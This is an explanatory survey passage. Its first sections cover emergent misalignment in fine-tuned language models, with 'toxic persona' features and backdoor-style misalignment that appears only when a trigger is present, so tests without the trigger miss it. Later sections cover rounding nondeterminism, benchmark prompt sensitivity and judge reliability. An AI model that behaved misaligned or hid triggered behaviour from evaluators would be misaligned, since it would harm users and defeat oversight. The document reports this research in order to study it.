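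The difference didn't show up in the models' answers either. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers between 1.8% and 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version between 4.5% and 8.0%. If anything, this is the opposite of the original control's result.

The second test measured curvature, because the model could easily drift along the direction of misalignment if the loss barely changed along it. Nadaf measured how a loss based on the model's behaviour rises with distance and fitted the exponent, as in the earlier comparison of x² and x⁴. The exponent was 2.001 in eight directions taken from the weight changes of misaligned models and 2.002 in random ones, so neither set contains a flat direction. The eight directions had about seven times the total curvature of the random ones, most of it in a few of the eight.

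Steepness fits the efficiency argument, since a short step in a steep direction changes behaviour a lot. But any fine-tuning might move the weights in steep directions, and Nadaf did not run the same test on directions from harmless fine-tuning. The result also comes from only one model. General damage is an unlikely explanation, because Chen and colleagues found that the MMLU basin is about equally wide in the directions of fine-tuning on secure and insecure code.

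### A persona from the training text

Several groups attribute the general direction to what the model learnt in pre-training. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes how models learn the behaviour of different types of people from text, some honest and some careless or misleading. If the model represents a careless or misleading character compactly, bad examples from one subject could strengthen that representation, and the character would then appear on every subject.

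Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a representation with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very long list. Researchers can look up which texts activate a feature most and add the feature to the hidden state to see its effect. Wang and colleagues named the feature that best pushed GPT-4o towards misalignment the "toxic persona" feature. It responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents.

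Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Adding single features to aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought them almost back to normal. They searched a million web documents for the likely source and found recurring stories about villains and domination. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reactivating some features that fine-tuning had suppressed also realigned the model, although suppressing many of these features in the original model did little to misalign it.

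Nadaf extracted persona directions before any fine-tuning by running the same replies through the model twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. The difference between the hidden states gave four directions for each of four subjects, and these overlapped far more between subjects than expected by chance.

| Treatment of Qwen2.5-14B | Misaligned answers |
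|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Same, with persona directions removed from the hidden states during training | 0.0% |
| Same, with random directions removed instead | 27.5% |
| Not fine-tuned, with persona directions added to the hidden states | up to 45.4% |

Removing the directions only after training reduced misalignment by 36%, so they seem necessary for the behaviour to form but account for only part of it afterwards. Nadaf acknowledges a serious weakness in the first result. The model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained on, so the treatment may have removed its ability to portray any bad character.

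### Closeness to the training data

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data, not a switch to an evil persona. They ran 822 questions and the training prompts through models that had not yet been fine-tuned, and measured how far each question's hidden state lay from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, questions closer to that average drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

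The figure somewhat overstates how good the prediction is, because it uses the best-performing layer and averages over groups of up to 20 questions. The pattern did appear in many layers, though. When Li and colleagues instead told the models to act evil, the relation between distance and harm was inconsistent and averaged close to zero.

They also rewrote training data in another form and kept the content, for example by turning medical advice into code or insecure code into advice. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. The direction of misalignment in the hidden states depended on the form too:

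| Models compared | Average cosine between directions |
|---|---|
| Medical and financial advice (Olmo) | 0.77 |
| Medical advice and insecure code (Olmo) | −0.04 |
| Medical advice and unpopular tastes (Qwen) | 0.80 |
| Medical advice and the same advice as code (Qwen) | 0.46 |
| Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code (Qwen) | −0.12 |

In Olmo, removing the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

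These results cast doubt on the idea that all misaligned models share a single direction. Nadaf found that three such models had shifted in nearly the same direction, with an average similarity of 0.90, but all three had learnt from bad advice, and Li and colleagues also find agreement among models trained that way. The results count less against the persona account in general, because fine-tuning might strengthen a persona most on questions that resemble the training data, whereas an instruction to act evil applies to every question. If so, the general solution in the loss landscape would have less influence on questions further from the training examples.

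A related difficulty is that the training data need not be malicious. In *Position* (2026), fine-tuning on unusual aesthetic preferences led to misalignment in 5.9% of coherent answers, and fine-tuning on scatological preferences did so in 4.5%. Neither dataset obviously implies an author with bad intent, yet these rates are similar to some that other researchers obtained with deliberately harmful code. Rates this low depend heavily on how answers are scored, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or the threshold substantially shifts the rate for identical answers.

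Tiny changes to the question can also have large effects. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight standard questions, in 200 variations. Across variations of a single question, the average harm score varied by 51 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Distance from the training data did not predict these changes, but a direction fitted to the harm scores of other questions predicted them moderately well.

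### Undoing the change

Betley and colleagues report that in Wang and colleagues' experiments, further training on a smaller number of harmless examples greatly reduced misalignment, even when the examples came from a different subject. Mixing in good examples from the start also helped, as misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure.

Rao and colleagues at first saw an even more dramatic recovery. Training on about 40 examples of good financial advice sharply reduced the model's misalignment rate, and the model stayed aligned when they trained it on bad advice again. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again, so its apparent immunity had been an artefact of the length difference. They conclude that the rapid recovery was largely an artefact too, although the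 model still realigned quickly with matched lengths.

A model can behave well on the standard questions even if its weights have not returned to where they were. Nadaf edited a misaligned model's weights to remove the persona directions, then added those directions to the hidden states at increasing strength. The probability of misaligned answers began to rise at the same strength as in the unedited model. Betley and colleagues also trained models that were misaligned only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, so a test without the trigger would have missed the misalignment.

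## Rounding errors that change the answer

Rounding errors can make a language model give different answers to the same prompt, even with fixed weights and greedy decoding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of binary digits and round the result of each addition, so the total can depend on the order of the additions.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit format. BF16 has no values between 1 and 1.0078.

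- Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
- Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1.

In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total for these numbers, although other sums still depend on the order.

The order changes because a server processes many users' requests together, in batches of varying size. When a batch is large, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can compute whole sums by itself. This would leave many cores idle when the batch is small, so the software then splits each long sum among several cores and adds their partial totals.

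Results can differ between runs because the batch size depends on how many other requests arrive at the same moment, which a user cannot see or control. A common explanation is that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab rejected this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) after repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and getting identical results.

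### One prompt, 80 completions

The AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The model produced 80 different completions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, ending with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". After that, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

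The company then switched to batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. Generating 1,000 short answers with a smaller model took 42 seconds with these routines and 26 seconds with the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running models, adopted them. The routines don't guarantee the same results on different types of GPU, because they depend on the GPU's architecture, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

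Rounding can also disrupt reinforcement learning, in which one program generates a model's answers and another uses them to update its weights. If the two programs round differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer. In one Thinking Machines Lab run with the mismatch left uncorrected, the model's reward collapsed partway through training. Training went smoothly when the two programs gave identical results or when a standard correction compensated for the mismatch.

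### How a near-tie flips

Suppose the top two tokens have scores, called logits, of 12.001 and 12.000, and no other token is likely. The ratio of their probabilities is e^0.001, so the probabilities are about 50.025% and 49.975%. If rounding lowers the first logit by 0.0006 and raises the second by the same amount, the second is now higher by 0.0002. The loss on the first token rises by only 0.0006, but greedy decoding now picks the second token, and the model computes every later token from a different text.

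Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how much rounding changes the gap between the top two logits. They ran a small Qwen model on each text alone and in a batch of 32, then compared 32,640 predictions.

| Format | Smallest non-zero change in the gap | Typical change | Top token flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.000001 | 0.000012 | 0 times |
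| FP16 | 0.0078 | 0.011 | 45 times |
| BF16 | 0.0625 | 0.084 | 320 times |

A gap of 0.001 would almost certainly survive in FP32, where the typical change is about 80 times smaller. In FP16, the other common 16-bit format, the typical change is ten times larger than the gap. BF16 can't represent such a gap between logits of this size, so it stores them either as equal or as 0.0625 apart.

Two tokens whose probabilities differ by several percentage points can have logits only one rounding step apart. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" was more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap of nearly six points in the first run corresponds to a logit difference of 0.125, which is one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32.

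Flips are rare at any one token, but they add up over a long answer. In a version of the small Qwen model fine-tuned on school mathematics, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found 197 flips in about 30,000 predictions, a rate of 0.65%. The answers averaged 119 tokens. If flips are independent, the share of answers with at least one should be

1 − (1 − 0.0065)^119 = 54%

They measured 53.8%. At the same rate, over 99% of 1,000-token answers would diverge.

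Training the model to widen small gaps can make near-ties rarer, but it doesn't reduce the rounding error. This training reduced the flips to 128 and the share of diverging answers to 38.1%, but accuracy fell from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining flips still had a median gap of 0.125.

A test can also miss the problem by chance. With texts of 384 tokens, more than half of the gaps changed in batches of 8 or 16, but none changed in batches of 32. With texts of 512 tokens, none changed at any of these sizes. Where no gaps changed, the software had used the same order of addition.

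### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before answering, so rounding errors have many chances to change one of them. Yuan and colleagues ran two reasoning models and two ordinary chat models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, one for every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation across the set-ups on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems.

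| Model | Accuracy, in points (BF16 / FP16 / FP32) | Answer length, in tokens (BF16 / FP16 / FP32) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 9,190 / 5,990 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 / 6.00 / 0 | 9,349 / 7,822 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 / 0 / 0 | 211 / 48 / 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 / 1.30 / 0 | 119 / 50 / 0 |

Response lengths aren't directly comparable between reasoning models, which could write up to 32,768 tokens, and the others, which were limited to 2,048. The accuracy figures are also rough, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. If rounding affected each problem independently, the expected spread would be at most 9.1 points, and would reach that only if the model had a 50% chance of solving every problem. The 9.15-point spread therefore probably includes some luck, unless certain set-ups raised or lowered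 accuracy on many problems at once.

Averaging over many runs, with tokens chosen at random according to their probabilities, reduces the effect of any single flip. With 64 runs per problem, the first model's average accuracy varied between set-ups by 0.37 points in BF16 and by 0.74 in FP32. Since accuracy varied more in the more precise format, most of the remaining variation probably comes from random sampling.

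FP32 needs about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, a compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in FP32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged with it.

### When the branches rejoin

Two responses can differ in wording and still give the same answer. "Queens, New York" and "New York City" are both correct because Queens is part of the city. On the larger MATH-500 set, over 90% of the DeepSeek-Qwen model's responses diverged at some point in BF16, but its accuracy varied by only about one percentage point. Gains and losses on different problems may have partly cancelled out.

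Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, counted how many final answers changed with batch size. Qwen2.5-7B attempted 256 school mathematics problems with greedy decoding, in batches of 16 and again in batches of 8. It got 89% right, and only 2.3% of its final answers differed between the two runs.

In three reasoning models that sampled their tokens at random, changing the batch layout changed between 10% and 22% of answers. All 132 changes were on problems where the model reached its token limit in at least one of the two runs, and none were among the 477 answers that finished within the limit both times. Running out of tokens is therefore the most direct cause, but problems that a model finishes quickly also tend to be easy. With a higher limit, one of the models still changed 17% of its answers, so the rate for hard problems with ample tokens is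 unknown.

Whether the final answer changes should depend mostly on how reliably the model can solve the problem. If the model gets it right with probability p after either token, and the two attempts are independent, exactly one will be right with probability 2p(1 − p). This is 9.5% when p is 0.95 and 50% when p is 0.5. Real branches share their text up to the flip, so they should disagree less often if that text already determines the method.

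### Is this chaos?

A system is chaotic if it stays within bounds while tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially. A difference of δ becomes about δe^(λt) after t steps, where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive.

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) argue that language models are chaotic. They slightly changed the embeddings of a prompt and found that, as the model wrote, its hidden states moved away from those of the original run in sudden jumps. But sudden jumps would also occur when the two runs chose different tokens, so the jumps alone don't show that differences grow exponentially inside the network. They also found that attention and feed-forward blocks enlarge small differences, while normalisation and adding each layer's output to the hidden state counteract this growth.

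These effects nearly balance, according to measurements in Khatri's *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). Khatri changed only the batch size in three models with 4 to 8 billion weights and compared their hidden states. In BF16, the states typically differed by about 1%, and the difference grew by a factor of only 1.01 per layer. Over 32 layers, it would grow by a factor of 1.4, compared with about 4 billion if it doubled at every layer. *TTrace* (2025), a study of errors in training software, also found rounding errors close to the precision of the number format in tests with 128 layers.

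Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, seem to contradict this. They changed embeddings by amounts far smaller than FP32's usual rounding steps. Most changes had no effect on the final hidden state, but a few made it jump, sometimes by more than a million times the size of the change. That ratio is huge mainly because the changes were so small; in Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden state never moved by more than 0.015. The two results are consistent if a tiny change that survives the first rounding quickly grows to the size of ordinary rounding error and then almost stops growing, since Khatri's differences were already that large at the start.

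Islam and colleagues also created a near-tie between two tokens and varied the embeddings over a fine grid around it. The winning token differed in about 16% of pairs of neighbouring points, in a pattern that looked like random speckle. The winner of a near-tie is therefore practically unpredictable, but this doesn't apply when one token has a clear lead.

Differences grow much faster once the model writes different tokens. In Khatri's BF16 runs, changing the batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of texts, and at the twentieth token 25% of the output pairs differed. None diverged in FP32. Khatri also trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property such as sentiment from the hidden states. At the twentieth token, the probes' classifications changed in 12.9% of cases where the two texts had diverged, but in only 0.15% where the tokens matched. The rate for matching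 tokens was already 0.12% at the fifth token, so rounding differences hardly accumulated while the text stayed the same. Yuan and colleagues believe these differences do accumulate over long chains of reasoning, which a 20-token test can't rule out.

Choosing a token stops most small differences from growing. If two runs have slightly different probabilities but choose the same token, they feed exactly the same embedding into the next step, though their stored hidden states for earlier tokens still differ slightly. Jones instead fed back an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, after a fixed prompt. Depending on the settings, the model either settled into a repeating loop or became chaotic. In one chaotic case the exponent was about 0.36, so a difference of 10⁻¹⁵ would grow to 0.01 in 83 steps. Even with 64-bit precision, changing only the batch layout eventually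 changed the most probable tokens in 173 of 192 chaotic cases and 7 of 192 repeating ones.

The growth in each step depends on how widely probability is spread across tokens. With two tokens, it is proportional to p(1 − p)/T, where p is the probability of one of them and T is the temperature. At T = 1, this factor is 0.25 for an exact tie and about 0.01 when one token has a probability of 99%. As T falls towards zero, Jones's loop approaches greedy decoding and the factor vanishes, except where two tokens are almost tied.

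## One changed character in a benchmark prompt

Replacing one punctuation mark in a prompt changes a model's input far more than rounding does, because it swaps one token's embedding for another's. It can also move a benchmark score by 20 points or more. Many benchmarks place a few solved examples before each question to show the model the answer format, with a separator between the examples. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried a line break and 29 symbols, such as "!", "#" and "&", as separators while keeping the examples and questions the same. The same separator goes between all the examples, so changing it alters the prompt in several places.

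They tested the chat versions of four open models on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). The table gives the spread (best score minus worst) in percentage points.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

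Qwen's MMLU spread should probably be 25.0 points, because the dollar sign's score in the full list is lower than the minimum given in the summary. The spread also depends heavily on the benchmark. Across the same 30 characters, Qwen's score varied by over 20 points on MMLU but by less than 2 on ARC-Challenge.

In the best-known earlier result, Sclar and colleagues (2023) reported differences of up to 76 points between prompt formats with the same meaning. They varied casing and spacing as well as separators.

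Su and colleagues claim that the right separator can put any model in the lead. Their MMLU scores don't fully support this for the three smaller models. When all three use the same separator, Qwen comes first with 25 of the 30 separators and Gemma with the other 5, including the line break. Llama could lead only if the models used different separators.

They also conclude that larger models are just as fragile, but the evidence is mixed. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is smaller for the 70B Llama than for the 8B one on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, and larger only on CommonsenseQA. The 8B model averaged 29.9% on that test, where guessing among five options would score 20%, so it had little room to fall. However, the standard deviation on MMLU, which uses all 30 scores and not just the highest and lowest, is slightly higher for the 70B model, at 4.1 points compared with 3.7.

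### Two outliers in GPT-4o's scores

GPT-4o had the widest range on MMLU, from 32.97% with "?" to 78.59% with "@". Its mean score was 69.30%, with a standard deviation of 8.80 points. Thirty scores that followed a bell curve would typically span about four standard deviations, or 36 points, with the mean near the middle. GPT-4o's best score was 1.1 standard deviations above the mean, and its worst was 4.1 below.

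The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so one or two distant scores can dominate it:

- "?" contributes (69.30 − 32.97)², or about 1,320
- ":", which scored 48.89, contributes (69.30 − 48.89)², or about 417
- all 30 separators together contribute 30 × 8.80², or about 2,320

Two characters therefore account for about three quarters of the variance in GPT-4o's scores. Most separators lower the score by a few points, but these two lower it far more. Without them, the standard deviation falls to 4.1 and the range to 17.6 points, close to the range for the small Llama. Of the 30 scores, 27 are between 65% and 79%.

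Guessing on MMLU would score 25%, so a model that scored 33% answered almost at random or gave many replies that the scoring program could not read. Both explanations are consistent with the numbers.

### Attention, and naming the separator

To find out why the separator matters so much, Su and colleagues used a task in which the model looks up a key in a list of keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. They then compared line breaks with spaces by removing parts of the input and measuring how much the output changed. By this measure, the correct key was 25% more important with line breaks than with spaces, a statistically significant difference. They infer that a good separator steers the model's attention towards the relevant example.

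These attention scores measure how strongly the output depends on a token, which is different from the attention weights inside the model. A model that answers correctly must depend on the correct key, so the increase may be a sign of success rather than its cause. The test also covers only one model, one artificial task and one pair of separators.

Another possible explanation is that models do better with separators they saw often in training. In a public fine-tuning dataset, the line break made up 67% of the separators counted. But "!" was not among the five characters counted, and it gave three of the four open models their best MMLU score. A separator that works well for some models also doesn't reliably work well for others, since "!" gave GPT-4o its third-worst score.

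Their remedy is to add a line naming the character that separates the examples. They tried this on three models, leaving out Gemma because it doesn't accept system prompts. The averages below are over all 30 characters.

| Model and benchmark | Average, without → with the line | Spread, without → with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 39.8 → 42.7 | 18.3 → 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 49.7 → 63.9 | 25.0 → 15.7 |
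| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU | 73.7 → 76.5 | 16.1 → 16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 29.9 → 57.8 | 29.1 → 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 81.7 → 83.1 | 5.1 → 2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, CommonsenseQA | 52.2 → 77.8 | 40.0 → 17.9 |

Adding the line raised the average in every case, including by 1.5 to 5.0 points on ARC-Challenge. The spread narrowed in only five of the nine combinations of model and benchmark and widened in the other four, so the line did not reliably make models less sensitive to the separator, although Su and colleagues describe the improvement as greater robustness.

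### Sensitivity in the model or in the scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. It criticises two common methods. In log-likelihood scoring, a program compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options and counts the most probable one as the model's answer, so the model never writes a reply. In pattern matching, the model writes a reply and a program searches it for a fixed form, such as "the answer is" followed by a letter.

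An invented example shows how log-likelihood scoring can go wrong. Suppose that, with one wording of a question, a model has a 97% chance of starting its reply with "The", a 1% chance of starting with "B" and a 0.8% chance of starting with "C". If it wrote a full reply, it would produce "The answer is C", which is correct. But the scoring program compares only the probabilities of the letters, so it records B. With another wording, the model might start with "C" and be marked correct, so the score would change even though the model's answer is the same.

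Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, asking each question with 12 instruction templates. The templates differed in wording, in how they labelled the options (with letters or numbers, for example) and in how they requested the answer. The researchers scored the replies with the usual methods, then with a judge, a second language model that checked whether each reply matched the correct answer, given the question and both answers.

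For Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between rankings under different templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the order never changes.

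On the MATH competition problems, the usual scoring program already recognises different ways of writing the same expression, and the rankings were about as stable with it as with the judge. The problem is therefore careless matching rather than automatic scoring itself.

### How far the objection reaches

One study varies the instruction template and the other varies the separator. A new template can directly change the form of the reply, for instance by asking for a number instead of a letter. A new separator contains no such instruction, so the objection might not apply to separators.

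However, Su and colleagues scored their models with the methods that Hua and colleagues criticise. They explain that they had to let GPT-4o write its replies because OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities, which implies that they used log-likelihood scoring for the open models. They scored GPT-4o's replies by pattern matching, and had to replace the first pattern because it did not read the replies correctly. The scores for "?" and ":" do not rule out a similar failure of the second pattern.

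The low scores of the open models also point to a problem with the scoring. Two of the models appear in both studies:

| Model | ARC-Challenge, Su and colleagues' average | ARC-Challenge, Hua and colleagues' average with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 82.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.9% | 90.3% |

The prompts differed too, but gaps of about 30 and 38 points suggest that the log-likelihood scores failed to measure much of the models' knowledge. Su and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment supports this. After training on ordinary instructions, a Llama model with 3 billion weights scored between 57.0% and 58.1% on MMLU across the 30 separators, a spread of only about one point, while the 8B model without this training never scored above 52.0%. The smaller model is unlikely to contain more knowledge, so it was probably better suited to the form of the test.

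The scoring method can also understate the effect of a prompt change. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, fine-tuned four models on many kinds of task and found a smaller gap between the best and worst prompts with log-likelihood scoring than with written answers. The correct option can remain slightly more probable than the others under every prompt even when the model's written answer would change. Sadrieh scored the written answers by their overlap with a reference answer, which is also rigid. But the replies Sadrieh inspected were all in the expected form, so in those cases the score changed because the answer did.

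Hua and colleagues' check with human graders also shows that some sensitivity is real. For each benchmark, the graders marked one model's replies to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Across the benchmarks, the model answered 27% of questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the figure was 48%. Some of these changes may just be flips between nearly tied tokens, which rounding alone can cause.

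A stable average can hide such changes. If a new template makes a model lose 10 correct answers on a 100-question benchmark and gain 10 others, its accuracy stays the same although a fifth of the results have changed. This may not matter much to someone comparing models on a large benchmark, but it can matter to someone who asks a single question. Model rankings can also change. Even with the judge, the correlation between rankings of the four open models on GPQA Diamond was only 0.50.

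The objection therefore casts much more doubt on the size of Su and colleagues' MMLU figures than on the claim that prompts affect answers. It doesn't establish how much of the spread would remain with better scoring. A direct test would be to have the same models write out their answers with each of the 30 separators, then have a judge compare those answers with the correct ones.

### Judges that depend on their own prompts

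A judge is also a language model, and its verdicts can change when someone rewords its instructions. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured this for 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge received every item under two differently worded instructions that asked for the same decision, such as whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate". They also gave the judge identical instructions twice, since many judges sometimes disagree with themselves. The cost of rewording is

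agreement between two identical runs − agreement between two wordings

When Claude Haiku rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, it gave the same rating on 99.8% of identical repeats and on 79.2% of reworded ones, a drop of 20.6 points. A judge with a lot of random variation can look better by this measure than it is. DeepSeek V4 Flash's agreement dropped only 5.4 points on the same task, but it was just 67.0% on identical repeats and so had less room to fall. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore left results out of their averages when agreement on identical repeats was below 90%.

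| Task | Possible verdicts | Average loss of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Factual correctness | yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Which reply is better | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Which passage is more relevant | A or B | 3.4 points |

They had set 2 points as the smallest loss of practical importance. Once they allowed for the fact that models from the same company tend to share weaknesses, only the losses on coherence and factual correctness were clearly above the threshold. Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a rating more chances to shift by one. When they counted 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low", the loss fell to 7.4 points.

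These results are compatible with Hua and colleagues' main finding, because their judge had the correct answer and only had to compare responses with it. When they replaced Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Gemma's standard deviation on ARC-Challenge stayed at about 0.005. The risk is greater when no correct answer exists and the judge must rely on its own assessment.

Alignment tests usually work this way, including those in the experiments on narrow fine-tuning. In those experiments, adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could also change the harm score a lot. Rewording both the questions and the judge's instructions would show how much the misalignment rate depends on phrasing.

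### Formats and long prompts in newer models

Su and colleagues' models date from 2024, while Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models, with 27 and 35 billion weights. Eliav wrote the same facts in four formats: Markdown (headings and bullet points), plain lines, prose and tables. The models answered questions about them. The facts were invented, so no model could have learnt them in training.

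With up to 64,000 tokens of text, every model answered 98% to 100% of the questions correctly in every format. Differences appeared only with longer texts:

| Model and length of text | Markdown | Plain | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 tokens | 81.7% | 38.3% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 256,000 tokens | 95.0% | 85.0% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 tokens | 66.7% | 86.7% | 66.7% | 81.7% |

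No format was best in every case. Plain lines were worst for Haiku but best for Sonnet 5 at its longest length. In about three quarters of its wrong answers with Markdown at that length, Sonnet 5 said it had too little information, so the format partly changed how often it declined to answer.

The near-perfect scores on shorter texts don't prove that these models are robust, because a test that nearly every model passes can't reveal differences. The smaller gaps on long texts may be chance. Each figure is based on 60 answers to 20 questions, so a 5-point gap is only 3 answers, while Haiku's 48-point gap is 29 answers. The work is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

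In a second experiment, Eliav gave the models between 10 and 160 rules to follow while writing an essay. In 28 of 30 comparisons between Markdown and plain lines, the share of rules they followed differed by less than 2.5 points. Gemini was an exception with other formats. With 40 rules, the share it followed was 18.1 points lower when the rules were in prose than in plain lines. Many of its failed replies contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like its own check of the rules. Format made little difference for most models but could still occasionally cause a complete failure, much as "?" and ":" did for GPT-4o.

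### Training on many wordings

Developers can also try to make the model itself less sensitive to prompts. Sadrieh first examined whether the sensitivity comes from bad prompts or from bad pairings of a prompt and a question. Suppose a model answers only the first of two questions correctly with prompt A, and only the second with prompt B. Both prompts score 50%, so comparing their averages shows no sensitivity, even though the prompt determines which question the model gets right. Across 11 test datasets, an average of 54% of the variation on individual questions canceled out in this way, and choosing one good prompt for everyone cannot remove that variation.

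An obvious way to reduce sensitivity to wording is to train on several wordings of every example. Each wording gives a slightly different loss, and so a different slope at the same weights. In a Llama model with about a billion weights, at least two wordings gave slopes with opposite signs for 57% of the weights. Averaging the slopes across wordings cancelled about a fifth of their size.

Sadrieh's method reduces this cancellation. It ignores the smallest fifth of each wording's slopes. Then, for each weight, it adds up the remaining slopes and averages only those with the same sign as the total. If three wordings give slopes of 3, 2 and −4, the ordinary average is 0.33. Their total is positive, so the method discards the −4 and averages the other two to get 2.5.

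In the two small models, with about 0.6 and 1 billion weights, the method roughly halved the variance of a question's score across prompts. It did not help the two 8B models in the same way. Sadrieh trained those with low-rank adapters and suspects merging slopes one weight at a time doesn't suit the adapters. The 8B models varied much less to begin with, which suggests that size does help in some settings. Shuffling many wordings together gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models but did not reduce the variance.

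Consistent answers can also be wrong. Sadrieh picked the six questions on which an ordinarily trained model's answers varied most. The new method made the answers to four of them identical across prompts, but one of those four answers was wrong. Even after training, the gap between the best and worst prompts was still 34% of the average score in the 8B Llama and 57% in the small one.

### What an evaluator should report

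A score from one prompt doesn't show how much the prompt contributed to it. In a study of 20 models and 39 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found that rephrasing prompts changed the models' ranking, and they recommended routinely testing with many prompts. The number need not be large, since Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge with 12 templates as with over 100.

The evaluator should choose the prompts before seeing any results, and then report several figures:

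- The average, the standard deviation and the worst score. The number of prompts belongs with them, because the range tends to grow as one tries more.
- How often each model leads when all of them use the same prompt. With a line break, Gemma beats Qwen on MMLU by 54.0% to 52.5%, but Qwen wins with 25 of the 30 separators.
- The share of questions on which the result changes with the prompt. Sadrieh leaves out questions that a model always gets wrong, since these would make it look stable.
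- The share of results that change when the evaluator repeats an identical prompt. Only variation beyond this level is due to the wording.
- The scoring method, with a check of some replies by hand, especially for prompts with unusually low scores. If a judge rates the replies without a correct answer to compare them with, the evaluator should reword its instructions too.

For GPT-4o on MMLU, this would mean reporting a median of 70.4%, a standard deviation of 8.8 across 30 separators and a worst score of 33.0%. Someone would also have to read the replies to the prompts with "?" and ":" before attributing the drop in accuracy to the model.

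## Prompts that mean the same but act differently

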